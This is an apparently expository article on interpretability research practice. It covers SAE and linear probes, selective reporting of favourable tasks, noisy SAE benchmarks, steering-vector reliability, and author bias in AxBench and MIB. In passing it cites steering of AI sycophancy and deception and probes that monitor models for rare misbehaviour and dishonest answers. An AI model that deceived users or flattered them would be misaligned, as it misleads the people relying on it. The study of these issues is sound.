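SAEs may still be useful for understanding data. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that pushed their classifier towards "harmless" and activated on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count. In the synthetic data, these instructions mostly accompanied harmless prompts. When the researchers added each of three such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, their classifiers rated almost all 900 resulting prompts harmless, whether they used latents or raw activations.

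Phrases found through raw activations, such as "Thanks so much for your help!", fooled the classifiers far less often. But Bricken and colleagues found these phrases by looking at single numbers in the activation, which rarely mean much alone. A stronger baseline is to run the whole probe over a large collection of text and see which tokens score highest.

Neel Nanda, senior author on the 2025 study, suggested this check to Kantamneni and Engels. They had found a latent that separated ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUROC of 0.82, but it activated mostly on punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. To their surprise, the ordinary linear probe exposed the same flaw, scoring punctuation highest across 2.8 million tokens of other text.

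The second flaw was in CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent activated on ungrammatical text, including sentences that CoLA labels as correct, such as "He will can go". Most of the linear probe's most confident disagreements with CoLA were also labelling errors, and one sentence ("An example of these substances be tobacco") was in the top five for both the latent and the probe.

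Kantamneni and colleagues then had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences. Their majority judgement differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them. When scored against the majority judgement, the single latent, a 128-latent probe and the linear probe were about equally accurate overall. On the sentences that CoLA had apparently mislabelled, the single latent did best and the linear probe worst, by a considerable margin.

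This is the one comparison that still favoured an SAE, but it is easy to overrate. The correct answer on a mislabelled sentence is the opposite of CoLA's label, so a coin flip would be right half the time and a probe that had learned CoLA's labels perfectly would always be wrong. The classifiers were equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. With a quarter of the labels wrong, a 30-point lead on the mislabelled sentences implies a 10-point deficit on the rest. The latent is useful for finding suspicious labels, but it isn't better at classifying sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical.

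SAEs also keep a practical advantage. Kantamneni and Engels found it much easier to spot flaws in the data by using latents, because public tools already show what each latent responds to. A linear probe gives only one direction, so they think it could miss a flaw that is only the second or third strongest pattern in the data. They suggest a test of how much researchers can discover in a short time might favour SAEs.

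### Would a perfect SAE have passed?

A reader's comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* questions the test itself. Suppose an SAE had found every concept that the model represents at a layer, with no errors. It would be extremely valuable for studying how the model works, but it might still lose to the baselines here, for three reasons:

- The model may represent the concept clearly at some other layer. Layer 20 was the best on average for the baselines, not for each task.
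- The model may not represent the concept as a direction at any layer. A baseline can still combine many weakly related signals.
- The concept may be made up of more basic concepts than the probe has latents.

According to a reply to the comment, using one layer does favour the baselines somewhat, but probably didn't make a big difference. Testing every method at several layers would settle this. The other two reasons limit what readers can conclude from the study about SAEs as tools for discovering unknown concepts. They matter less for detecting a known concept, which requires a good classifier regardless of why the SAE failed.

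*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations, where the true concepts are known. Linear probes trained on these activations reached an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. A perfect SAE would have recovered the concepts, so the gap comes from the shortcomings of current SAEs. This result doesn't show how a perfect SAE would do on the 113 real datasets.

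### Later tests

Results from 2026 are mostly consistent with the negative result. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compared probes on eight text-classification datasets from SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs. Probes on SAE latents and on raw activations both scored 92.21. A related method, which computes the best sparse list for each activation separately instead of using a trained encoder, scored 92.38. That 0.17 lead is about as large as the reported uncertainty in the raw-activation score (0.16).

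In *Shaped SAEs* (2026), the new SAEs beat the available older ones on SAEBench at both layers tested, but they were only marginally better on the 113 datasets. Anyone who saw only the SAEBench results would expect a more general improvement.

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, objects that such evaluations mostly use clean labels and test data similar to the training data, and so may underestimate how useful SAEs are in practice. Kantamneni and colleagues tested wrong labels on all their datasets, so the objection is stronger for test data that differs from the training data, which they examined with only eight datasets. Smith and colleagues also found that SAE probes did worse than baseline probes on unfamiliar prompts, but they tested only one task.

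Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, note that earlier studies either shrank both classes together or kept at least 5% of the examples positive, which left very rare positives untested. Someone monitoring a model for rare misbehaviour might have three positive examples and thousands of negative ones. In the paper's experiments with 1 to 10 positives, using all the available negatives instead of an equal number raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonest answers. A study that discards the extra negatives to balance the classes would therefore understate how well probes perform with so few positives.

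## How reporting only favourable tasks creates an advantage

The probing study reported all 113 of its datasets, including the many on which SAE probes lost. If it had reported only the datasets where an SAE probe happened to win, SAE probes would have looked like a promising new method. A simple probability calculation shows how easily this can happen with a method that has no advantage.

### How a useless method can win

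Suppose a new method and its baseline are equally good, and chance decides which scores higher on each task. If the authors test eight independent tasks, there are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns of wins and losses. One pattern has no wins, 8 have one win and 28 have two, so the other 219 have at least three. The authors therefore have a 219/256 chance, about 86%, of being able to write a paper that reports only three tasks and shows their method winning on all of them.

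If the authors had named three tasks before testing, a useless method would have had only a 1/8 chance of winning all three. If a good method wins each task with probability 80%, it wins all three named tasks 51% of the time, about four times as often as a useless one. If the authors may instead pick any three of eight tasks after testing, a good method almost always has three wins to report, but a useless one does too 86% of the time. The ratio drops from about 4 to less than 1.2, so the same published table is almost no evidence that the method is good.

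Suppose the true difference between a method and its baseline is zero on each of 20 tasks, and the measured differences are independent and normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. The best five then average about 1.21σ. If σ is 4 points, a paper on those five tasks reports an average gain of about 4.9 points, while the 15 unreported tasks average a loss of about 1.6.

Tasks in a suite usually have something in common, which limits what selection can achieve. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation ρ, each measured difference splits into a shared part and a part of its own:

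dᵢ = σ · (√ρ · c + √(1 − ρ) · eᵢ)

Here c is the same for all tasks and eᵢ is specific to task i. Picking tasks can't change c, so the expected gain shrinks to 1.21σ · √(1 − ρ), or 0.86σ when ρ is 0.5. But c can still make even a complete report too favourable, however many tasks it covers. This happens, for example, if a lucky random seed raises the new method's scores on every task.

Both gains are proportional to σ, so they are largest on noisy tasks. Measurement noise falls with the square root of the number of test examples. If noise is the only source of variation, authors who choose among tasks with 100 examples each can gain ten times as much as those who choose among tasks with 10,000.

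A method is often better on some tasks and worse on others. Suppose the true differences average zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, and independent noise has a standard deviation of 4 points. The measured differences then have a standard deviation of 5 points (since 3² + 4² = 5²), and the best five of 20 tasks average 6.1 points. Rerunning those five tasks on fresh data should give a gain of 2.2 points, because true differences account for 9/25 of the original gain and the rest was noise. The rerun would seem to confirm a smaller version of the claim, and readers would need the results from the other 15 tasks to see that the method has no overall advantage.

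### What else authors can select

Researchers also choose the models, layers, latents, steering strengths, metrics, sample outputs and wording of the judge's prompt. Three models, four layers and three metrics give 36 versions of the same results table. If the 36 averages varied independently, the best would be about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. They are usually correlated, but even at a correlation of 0.75 the best would be about one standard deviation above the mean.

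Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) show in *Steering off Course* how much the settings can matter. One method they tested was the function vector, which combines the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Adding the vector should make the model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without any examples in the prompt. With the default settings, only 20% of the combinations of model and task reached 90% of the accuracy that five examples give. This rose to 52% after the researchers searched over more strengths and numbers of heads. Some of that increase comes from useful tuning, but some is probably luck, because they took the best score over all settings and each test had only 50 word pairs.

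Researchers have even more to choose from when a paper presents latents or circuits. A circuit is a group of connected neurons that seem to do one job together. A large network contains so many possible groups that some will look meaningful by chance, so a researcher who tells a plausible story about one should correct for all the others they could have picked. Pictures of what single neurons respond to have the same problem, since those in a paper's opening figure are often much clearer than typical ones. Such examples are good for explaining an idea or suggesting a hypothesis, but they show a method at its best. Someone looking for faults in a deployed model needs to know how the method performs on average or at its worst.

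Much research on circuits also uses toy tasks that a person could solve with a short program. This makes the circuit easier to find, because researchers can guess the program and then look for it in the network. Nobody can do this for the harder problems that people need neural networks for. Researchers often give no particular reason for choosing one toy task over another, so readers can't rule out that they tried several and kept the one with the tidiest explanation. Some of these studies examine their chosen task very thoroughly, but that doesn't establish how well the method would work on others.

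### Honest narrowing of scope

Researchers can have good reasons to test only part of a suite. In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) praise a paper that used 17 datasets from their archive, a public collection for classifying sequences of measurements such as heartbeats. The paper's authors explained that they chose small datasets because their algorithm was slow. This is a good reason because they could have known the sizes before running anything.

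"Due to space limitations" is a worse reason, because a scatter plot takes up the same space for five datasets as for 85, and lack of space doesn't explain the choice of these five.

Suppose a paper claims that a method steers personality traits, and tests it only on personality traits. The authors may have planned this from the start. Or they may have also tried famous people and writing styles, seen the method fail on those, and decided that it was really for personality. They could sincerely write the same introduction in either case. The narrower claim may be true even in the second case, but the authors can't confirm it with the same results that suggested it. They would need to test the method on new personality traits.

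Readers can't tell these two histories apart without a list of everything the authors tried. Disclosing the selection rule also helps. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, state that they kept the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag, so readers know which concepts their steering scores leave out.

### Two demonstrations with time series

Dau and colleagues invented a deliberately useless method to show how reporting only favourable tasks can make a method look better than it is. The baseline classifies each time series by finding the most similar one in the training data. Their method, "FQT (First Quarter Truncation) distance", does the same after deleting the first quarter of every series.

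They then wrote a mock report on 20 datasets from the archive, using real results. FQT has the lower error rate on all 20, by 2.7 percentage points on average and by 6.8 at most. If a win means an improvement of at least one point, FQT wins on 19 of the 85 datasets in the archive at the time and loses or draws on the other 66. The mock report contains all 19 wins, plus one improvement of 0.8 points. The losses are generally larger than the wins, and on one dataset of medical images the error rate rises by 23 points.

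The 20 wins are also less independent than they look. Five of the datasets have "Phalanx" in their names and are apparently variants of the same data, so anything that improves results on one may well improve them on the others.

FQT is so simple that most readers would see through it. Dau and colleagues point out that many other methods would be slightly better on a few datasets and much worse on most, and that authors could make some of them sound plausible. They don't accuse anyone of doing this.

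Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, asked how many real methods could benefit from selective reporting. They ran 13 forecasting methods, from classical statistics to neural networks, on the same datasets. For each method, they looked for a small set of those datasets on which it would rank first or in the top three.

| Datasets reported | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
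|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| 4 | 6 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| 6 | – | 10 of 13 |

TCN, a neural network, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, yet selective reporting could have made it look like the best method on six. The table shows how much freedom authors have to choose favourable datasets, but it doesn't measure how often they do so. There are hundreds of ways to choose four datasets from the pool, and a method counts if any one of these choices ranks it first.

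Reporting more datasets reduced the problem in this experiment because the pool stayed the same size, so larger subsets left less to choose from. Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, show that the opposite happens when the pool grows too. If authors always report the best third of the tasks they tried, a useless method averages between 1.0σ and 1.1σ, whether they report 5 tasks or 100. But the average needed for statistical significance at the 5% level falls from 0.74σ for 5 tasks to 0.16σ for 100. A long results table therefore doesn't protect against selective reporting if twice as many tasks were left out.

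### Steering vectors on more behaviours

In interpretability, steering vectors provide the best evidence of how results change when other people choose the tasks. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced one of the most widely used methods in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They gave Llama 2 multiple-choice questions paired with opposite answers and computed difference-in-means vectors from its activations. They tested seven behaviours relevant to AI safety, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and reported that the method could steer all seven.

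Their table contains an exception. In the larger model, adding the sycophancy vector lowered the average probability of a sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, though subtracting it lowered the probability further, to 0.56. They published this result, which is evidence against deliberate omission. However, they compared layers on the held-out test questions, which usually makes a method look slightly better than it is. The effect is probably small here because nearly the same layers were best for every behaviour.

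Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, applied the method to 40 datasets. They kept the original safety datasets and added others about a model's persona, drawing three at random from each category of a large public collection. They also analysed each question separately, not just the average. For each question, they measured how strongly the model preferred the desired answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a line. The slope is positive if steering works and negative if it pushes the model away from the desired answer.

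On several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. Many behaviours were close to unsteerable. The datasets with a weak and divided response included one about preferring immediate rewards, which is among the original seven behaviours. An average can be positive while many individual answers move the wrong way, so reporting averages had hidden some of the problem even on the original tasks.

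Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. On some datasets, a vector worked much better when the desired answer was "A" than when it was "B", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training data. Changing the prompts doesn't seem to fix the unreliability either. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares seven types of prompt for computing the vectors. With every type, the vectors had the desired effect on average but often had the opposite effect on individual questions. No type was clearly the best.

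How a steering method compares with prompting also depends on the behaviours. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. A language model scored from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer showed the behaviour:

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
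| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering beats prompting in the first two rows and loses badly in the last two, so a paper's conclusion would depend on which rows it reported. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can amplify tendencies a model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. If they are right, a paper that tested only personality traits could honestly limit its claims to them, but it would still have to report the side effects. Over all trials, steered answers scored 44 for relevance, while the prompting baselines scored 79 and 82. The steered average may include steering strengths that no user would choose, but publishing only the trait scores would hide the lower relevance.

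Authors could narrow their claims more credibly if they could predict where steering works. Braun (2026) studied 36 behaviour datasets in the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and found that steering is more reliable when the training examples agree on a direction and the two groups of activations separate cleanly along it. Bas and Novak found that the gap between positive and negative examples barely correlated with how well steering worked (−0.05 over 50 behaviours). Both findings may be right, because Bas and Novak looked at the size of the gap, while clean separation also depends on how widely the examples scatter. Checking for agreement and separation requires only the training data, so authors could do it before seeing any steering results.

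The choice of model matters as much. Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa, which tries to make answers more factual by comparing the model's predictions at its last layer with those at an earlier one. The original study had used only the first generation of Llama models. Across ten models, DoLa raised the share of questions with the right answer ranked first in two, left it unchanged in five and lowered it in three. The share rose from 26% to 32% in the first Llama model but fell from 44% to 39% in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2. DoLa's developers may simply have used the open models that were popular in 2023, but their claim was still much too broad for the evidence.

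*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a blog post by several steering researchers, says that most steering methods do well on datasets made for them, and that results on earlier datasets or common benchmarks are often missing.

None of these studies shows that anyone hid a failed task. Proof of deliberate omission is rare and would have to come from private logs or a confession. If a second team finds worse results on new tasks, the original claim was too broad, but the first team may never have tried those tasks.

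### How noisy SAE benchmarks are

Researchers who propose a new SAE design usually support it with small improvements on SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much those scores vary by chance. Chanin, who had also worked on the 40-dataset steering study, evaluated the same SAE five times with different random seeds. From the spread, he calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is unlikely (at the 95% level) to be noise:

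| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with 5 latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Quality of the latents' labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Removing an irrelevant cue by switching off 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Damaging only the intended probe by switching off 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On the last metric, a new SAE could score almost twice as high as an old one without being better. These thresholds apply to a single planned comparison, so authors who try ten variants and report the best need a larger difference.

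Training an SAE also involves chance. Chanin trained four similar SAE variants three times each, and on many of the metrics, each of the three runs had a different winner. On only 7 of 34 metrics were the differences between variants clearly larger than the noise, and four of those 7 just measured how well the SAE reconstructs activations. The variants may have been almost equally good, leaving little difference to measure. But researchers make this kind of comparison when they adjust a design, and a single run would have produced a winner even if the difference was due to chance.

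The metrics' rankings of these similar SAEs were also almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.08. This makes it easy to find a metric that favours a given variant. If four equally good variants are ranked on six unrelated metrics, each variant has an 82% chance, or 1 − (3/4)⁶, of coming first on at least one.

The tests in the last two rows have another defect besides noise. When the researcher switches off 500 latents, their scores get worse as an SAE trains, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin recommends dropping both tests. The 113-dataset version of probing was the most reliable metric of overall quality, which he attributes partly to the number of datasets.

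### Remedies and their limits

Authors can remove the opportunity to select favourable tasks by naming their tasks before they run them. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) fixed a list of 67 behaviours in advance, from coding to creative writing, and applied the same test on every model to check whether steering moved each behaviour in the intended direction. It kept 52 behaviours for each of two Gemma models and 47 for a Qwen model, so readers can see that 15 to 20 behaviours failed on each model and that the later analyses cover only those that passed.

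A promise to test on every dataset is weaker if nobody enforces it. From about 2006 to 2011, researchers had to make an informal pledge to test on all of the UCR archive's datasets before they could access it. Some then used only a few. Dau and colleagues suspect that some of these researchers avoided citing the archive so that the broken pledge would not be noticed. Authors can also run their experiments first and then claim to have chosen the tasks in advance, unless they registered a dated list beforehand.

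Publishing every result costs little, since a spreadsheet online can hold any number of tasks. It also lets readers do their own checks. Oh (2026), in *Position*, proposes three for a claim that one method beats another:

- The average difference should be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between tasks.
- The method should win on more than 60% of the tasks.
- It should take the removal of more than 20% of the tasks to reverse the ranking.

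On ten public leaderboards, more than half of the comparisons between top models failed at least one of the three checks. But the checks can't detect missing tasks. The invented method described earlier gained 10 and 8 points on two tasks and lost 2 and 4 on two others. It fails when all four tasks are reported, because it wins on only half of them, but it easily passes all three checks when only the two gains are reported.

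Researchers who report every task in a benchmark can still choose which benchmark to use. Yang and colleagues point out that each existing steering benchmark covers only some of the relevant questions, such as side effects on safety or performance in other languages. Complete results from one benchmark can therefore leave out damage that the method causes.

Authors can also report an interval for the average gain to show its uncertainty. This helps against reading too much into small differences but not against selection. The best 5 of 20 results of a useless method average 1.21σ, and the usual 95% interval runs from 0.34σ to 2.09σ. The interval excludes zero because the formula assumes the five tasks are a random sample.

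Komiyama and Maehara's test deals with selection directly, by having somebody else draw a random sample. It works as follows, if σ is known and each task's result is independent and follows a bell-shaped distribution:

1. The authors report an average gain P over n tasks. The ordinary test computes P · √n / σ and calls the gain significant at the 5% level if the result is above 1.645. The best 5 of 20 typically give 1.21 · √5 = 2.7, so a useless method passes.
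2. One could instead compare P with the best 5 of 20 results that pure chance would produce. A useless method would rarely pass, but this requires knowing that the authors tried 20 tasks. It is also harsh on honest authors. If they picked five tasks at random and their method's true gain was a full σ, they would still usually fail.
3. Komiyama and Maehara therefore keep the ordinary test but require the gain to be significantly above a minimum, such as 0.5σ, instead of just above zero. Otherwise authors with many tasks could claim a gain too small for anyone to check.
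4. An inspector draws m new tasks at random from the same population, runs both methods on them and computes the average gain I.
5. The inspector then calculates

   z = (P − I) / (σ · √(1/n + 1/m))

   and concludes that the reported tasks were a biased selection if z is above 1.645.

Suppose the authors report an average of 1.21σ on five tasks and the inspector finds an average of zero on five others. Then z = 1.21 / √0.4 = 1.9, and the inspector rejects the claim that the reported tasks are a fair sample. Because the inspector's average is noisy, testing five tasks would expose this useless method only about 65% of the time, compared with about 96% if the inspector tested 20.

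Komiyama and Maehara tried the test on 66 real classification datasets. Gradient-boosted trees, the kind of classifier that XGBoost builds, did better on average than logistic regression. By choosing the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression, they could make it look better than the trees, with a p-value of 0.0026. An inspector with five random datasets caught the bias in 959 of 1,000 trials. The detection rate was probably so high because logistic regression was actually worse, which pulled the inspector's average below zero.

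The test requires a population of tasks to draw from. In this experiment the inspector drew from the same 66 datasets as the authors, but most interpretability papers have no agreed list of tasks. For steering, the inspector could use the concepts in AxBench or the collection of behaviours that Tan and colleagues sampled. If the authors openly limited their claim to personality traits, the inspector must draw only personality traits too, or the test will flag honest authors. Getting the method running on new tasks also takes work and computing time. A high z doesn't show why the sample was biased, because authors who hid failures and authors who happened to start with easy tasks can get the same result.

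## When the authors of a benchmark also propose a method

In many interpretability benchmarks, the people who choose the tasks, write the scoring rules and run the rival methods are also evaluating a method of their own. In Komiyama and Maehara's test, by contrast, an inspector with no method to promote draws the new tasks.

### How an interest affects a comparison

Developers naturally build a benchmark around the problems they have been working on, to which they have already adapted their method. They also tend to measure what the method was meant to improve. The data format can also favor their method. For example, a benchmark that supplies matched pairs of texts suits methods that learn from pairs.

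Developers know their own method better than a rival method, and they can keep adjusting theirs until it performs better and then stop. They seldom go back to adjust the rival method. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* adds that researchers often accept a rival method's poor result when a programming error caused it, but would search stubbornly for the same error in their own method's code.

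This habit alone can make one of two equally good methods look better. As an invented example, suppose 30% of all set-ups contain an error that lowers the score by 10 points, and the developers find 90% of such errors in their own method but 30% in the rival's. Undetected errors then lower their method's score by 0.3 points on average and the rival's by 2.1, a gap of 1.8 points.

### Three conditions for neutrality

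In 2013, *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* proposed three conditions for calling a comparison neutral:

- The comparison itself is the main purpose of the paper, which doesn't introduce a promising new method.
- The authors are reasonably neutral.
- They choose the evaluation criteria, methods and datasets in a rational way.

Authors who have experience with the methods can still meet the second condition. A statistician who has used several of them in consulting work is more neutral than someone who published one six months ago. To meet the third condition, authors could include every method used in at least three applied studies and draw a sample of datasets from the field in question. By these standards, the comparison in a paper on a new method only illustrates that the method is promising, and other teams should do the real comparison.

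Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, measured how much it matters who does the comparing. They looked at methods for cleaning up data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. From 27 studies, they collected pairs of methods that the newer method's developers had compared and that other researchers had compared again later. They then counted how often the newer method came out ahead:

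| What they counted | Paper introducing the newer method | Later comparisons by others |
|---|---|---|
| Overall result of each paper | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Each separate test within a paper | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

A tie counts as half a win. Both columns cover the same pairs, so the developers facing easier rivals can't explain the difference. The later comparisons still favoured the newer methods more than half the time, which Buchka and colleagues take as a sign of real progress. The further 30 points in the first row are their estimate of the optimism.

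That estimate is rough. The person who extracted the results knew which papers had introduced the method, the counts ignore the size of each lead, and the usual confidence intervals couldn't be used because the comparisons weren't independent. Some of the gap may also come from selective publication rather than the developers' conduct. If ten teams try the same idea and only the two with lucky results publish, later tests will show weaker results even if both teams ran their comparisons fairly. Boulesteix, who is also an author of this study, had long campaigned for neutral comparisons, so the study isn't entirely neutral itself. The data and code are public, so others can check the counts.

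### How ReFT-r1 learns its direction

AxBench doesn't meet the first condition, because Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1 in the same paper. In a 2024 paper, seven of the eight authors had also developed LoReFT, the fine-tuning method that came second in steering on AxBench.

ReFT-r1 stands for rank-1 representation fine-tuning. It leaves the language model unchanged and learns a single direction w, of length 1, which serves for both detection and steering. Training on a response that expresses the concept works as follows:

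1. For each token i, compute a detection value aᵢ = max(0, w·hᵢ), where hᵢ is the token's activation.
2. Average the k largest detection values to get a strength s.
3. Add s·w to the activation of every token, and let the model compute how likely it would be to write the response.
4. Adjust w to reduce

   loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | earlier tokens, edited activations) + λ · Σ aᵢ

   where yₜ is the response's token t, and the second sum covers only the tokens outside the top k.

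Suppose a response has five tokens with detection values of 0, 0, 2, 6 and 4, and k is 2. The strength is then 5, the average of 6 and 4, and the penalty is 2λ. The first part of the loss rewards a direction that makes the model more likely to write the response. The second pushes the remaining detection values towards zero, so that only a few tokens signal the concept.

Wu and colleagues describe this as combining the training of a linear probe with that of a steering vector. But the formula has no term that compares the detection values with labels, as a probe's would. The detection values instead affect the strength of the edit, so a direction with low values on these responses would barely change the model's output.

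Much of ReFT-r1's design matches what AxBench measures. ReFT-r1 learns to make the model write responses like those of GPT-4o-mini, which is also the judge. LoRA and LoReFT do the same, but DiffMean and SAEs don't train on the model's output. If AxBench scores a text by its highest-scoring token, as in one of its two descriptions, concentrating the signal on a few tokens helps with detection. Including both detection and steering in one benchmark also highlights that ReFT-r1 can do both, which LoRA can't.

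The tuning rule may also have helped ReFT-r1. Wu and colleagues tuned on ten concepts, which are also among the 500 in the main test. For the methods that learn a direction, they chose the settings with the best detection AUROC, even though those methods were also tested on steering. This shortcut is reasonable for ReFT-r1, which uses detection to set the strength of its edit, but riskier for a method whose best settings for detection are bad for steering.

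It is fair to train a method for the job it has to do. ReFT-r1 also didn't get an unusually large search over settings. For the smaller Gemma, the values listed in the paper allow 192 combinations each for ReFT-r1 and the linear probe, 48 for a plain trained steering vector and 40 for LoRA.

### AxBench without its authors' methods

The simplest check is to remove the authors' own methods from the results. The judge graded each answer separately, so removing ReFT-r1 and LoReFT doesn't change any other steering score. Prompting still comes first and DiffMean still beats the SAEs, so the main result doesn't depend on the authors' methods. The result is also more credible because it was somewhat unwelcome to Wu and colleagues, whose new method lost to prompting.

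But removing the new method's rows from a results table doesn't correct the scores that remain. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* considers this approach and warns that the older methods may have received too little attention to perform as well as they could. Wu and colleagues also offered collections of ReFT-r1 and DiffMean vectors as replacements for SAEs, so a low SAE score helped them too. However, they ran extra experiments with other ways of steering with SAEs, and got advice on selecting latents from Neel Nanda, who had helped develop the Gemma Scope SAEs.

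The claim that depends most on the authors' choices is that ReFT-r1 narrows the gap to prompting. One can express this as the share of the distance from DiffMean to prompting that ReFT-r1 covers:

share = (ReFT-r1 − DiffMean) / (prompting − DiffMean)

| Setting | DiffMean | ReFT-r1 | Prompting | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.297 | 0.633 | 0.698 | 84% |
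| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.178 | 0.509 | 0.731 | 60% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.322 | 0.630 | 1.075 | 41% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.158 | 0.401 | 1.072 | 27% |

If Wu and colleagues had reported only the first row, they could have called the two methods nearly equal. They published all four rows, so readers can see that this claim is much weaker for the larger model.

The choice of baseline matters even more than the setting. DiffMean involves no training, so the supervised steering vector is a much closer comparison to ReFT-r1. It also learns one vector from the wanted responses but has no detection step. In AxBench it came last, with an average steering score of 0.026, and at layer 20 of the smaller model it scored 0.001. But the vector that Heyman and Vandeputte trained on the wanted responses for the same model and layer scored 0.504, almost the same as ReFT-r1. With 0.504 as the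 baseline instead of DiffMean's 0.178, ReFT-r1 closes only 2% of the gap to prompting. Any differences in detail between the two experiments are unlikely to explain why the steering vector's scores differ by 0.5.

The way AxBench sets the steering strength may be to blame. It multiplies a factor between 0.2 and 5 by the largest detection value in the test data, which makes sense for vectors of length 1. The supervised steering vector had no fixed length, so its length counts twice, once in the detection value and once in the vector itself. Suppose the vector has length 10, and activations extend up to 50 units in its direction. In training, the vector shifts each activation by 10. The largest detection value is 50 × 10 = 500, so in the test even the smallest factor shifts activations by 0.2 × 500 × 10 = 1,000. If Wu and colleagues followed the procedure they describe, they probably tested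 the vector at strengths far above the one used in training. They report that the vector was also hard to steer with when they fixed its length at 1.

Nothing suggests that the team weakened this baseline on purpose. But the baseline's inventors would surely have looked for a mistake after seeing a score as low as 0.001, and nobody on the team had the same reason to look.

The comparison between LoReFT and LoRA has a similar weakness, because AxBench used an unusually small LoRA. It also applied both methods at the same four layers, which suits LoReFT because LoReFT makes small edits at selected places. AxBench is therefore poor evidence that LoReFT steers better than LoRA.

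An interest can also affect the wording. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues transferred ReFT-r1 vectors between the two Gemma models with a learned linear map. They write that the transferred vectors still steer better than other methods, including fine-tuning. Their own tables contradict this:

| Target model, layer 20 | Transferred ReFT-r1 | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.444 | 0.641 | 0.722 |
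| Gemma-2-9B | 0.541 | 0.602 | 0.777 |

### Other benchmarks with authors in the race

The same overlap exists in a much larger collaboration. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which presents the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has 23 authors from 11 institutions. The benchmark has two tracks, and a method by one of the paper's authors came first in each.

The first track of MIB compares methods for finding which connections inside a model matter for a task. The best method on average, EAP-IG-inputs, uses gradients to estimate how much replacing the signal on each connection would change the model's answer. It comes from a 2024 paper whose first author, Michael Hanna, also worked on MIB.

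The second track tests whether a method can find where the model stores a particular intermediate result. For instance, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 doesn't. Suppose a researcher has found where the model represents the carried one. Replacing that part of the activation in the first sum with the corresponding part from the second should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

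Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best on this track overall. It learns new directions in the activations, and it is trained to maximise the same score that the track uses. Atticus Geiger, first author of the DAS paper, was one of MIB's three track leaders. Mueller and colleagues call the win "not surprising", because only DAS learns its directions with guidance from the hypothesised algorithm. The other methods also trained on the score, but only to select among existing neurons, principal components or SAE latents. For the carried one in Gemma, selected neurons did slightly better than DAS, producing the predicted answer in 33% of swaps, averaged over layers, compared with 31%, though neither result was better than chance.

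Hanna and Geiger had a less visible advantage. They are listed in the paper's contributions among the nine people who ran the baseline evaluations, so their methods had experts running them. The first track also included two methods by researchers who are not authors of MIB, uniform gradient sampling (Li and Janson) and information flow routes (Ferrando and Voita). Mueller and colleagues had to adapt information flow routes to fit their definition of a circuit.

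MIB has two safeguards against this. Mueller and colleagues chose two of the four main tasks because interpretability researchers had hardly studied them, so it is unlikely that anyone had already fitted a method to them. Outsiders can also submit their own results, which MIB scores on private test data and posts on public leaderboards. If Li and Janson think their method would do better with different settings, they can submit new results with those settings. But they can't change how MIB calculates the score, and whoever designed that calculation decided what counts as success. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe a benchmark as a claim about what should matter to a field.

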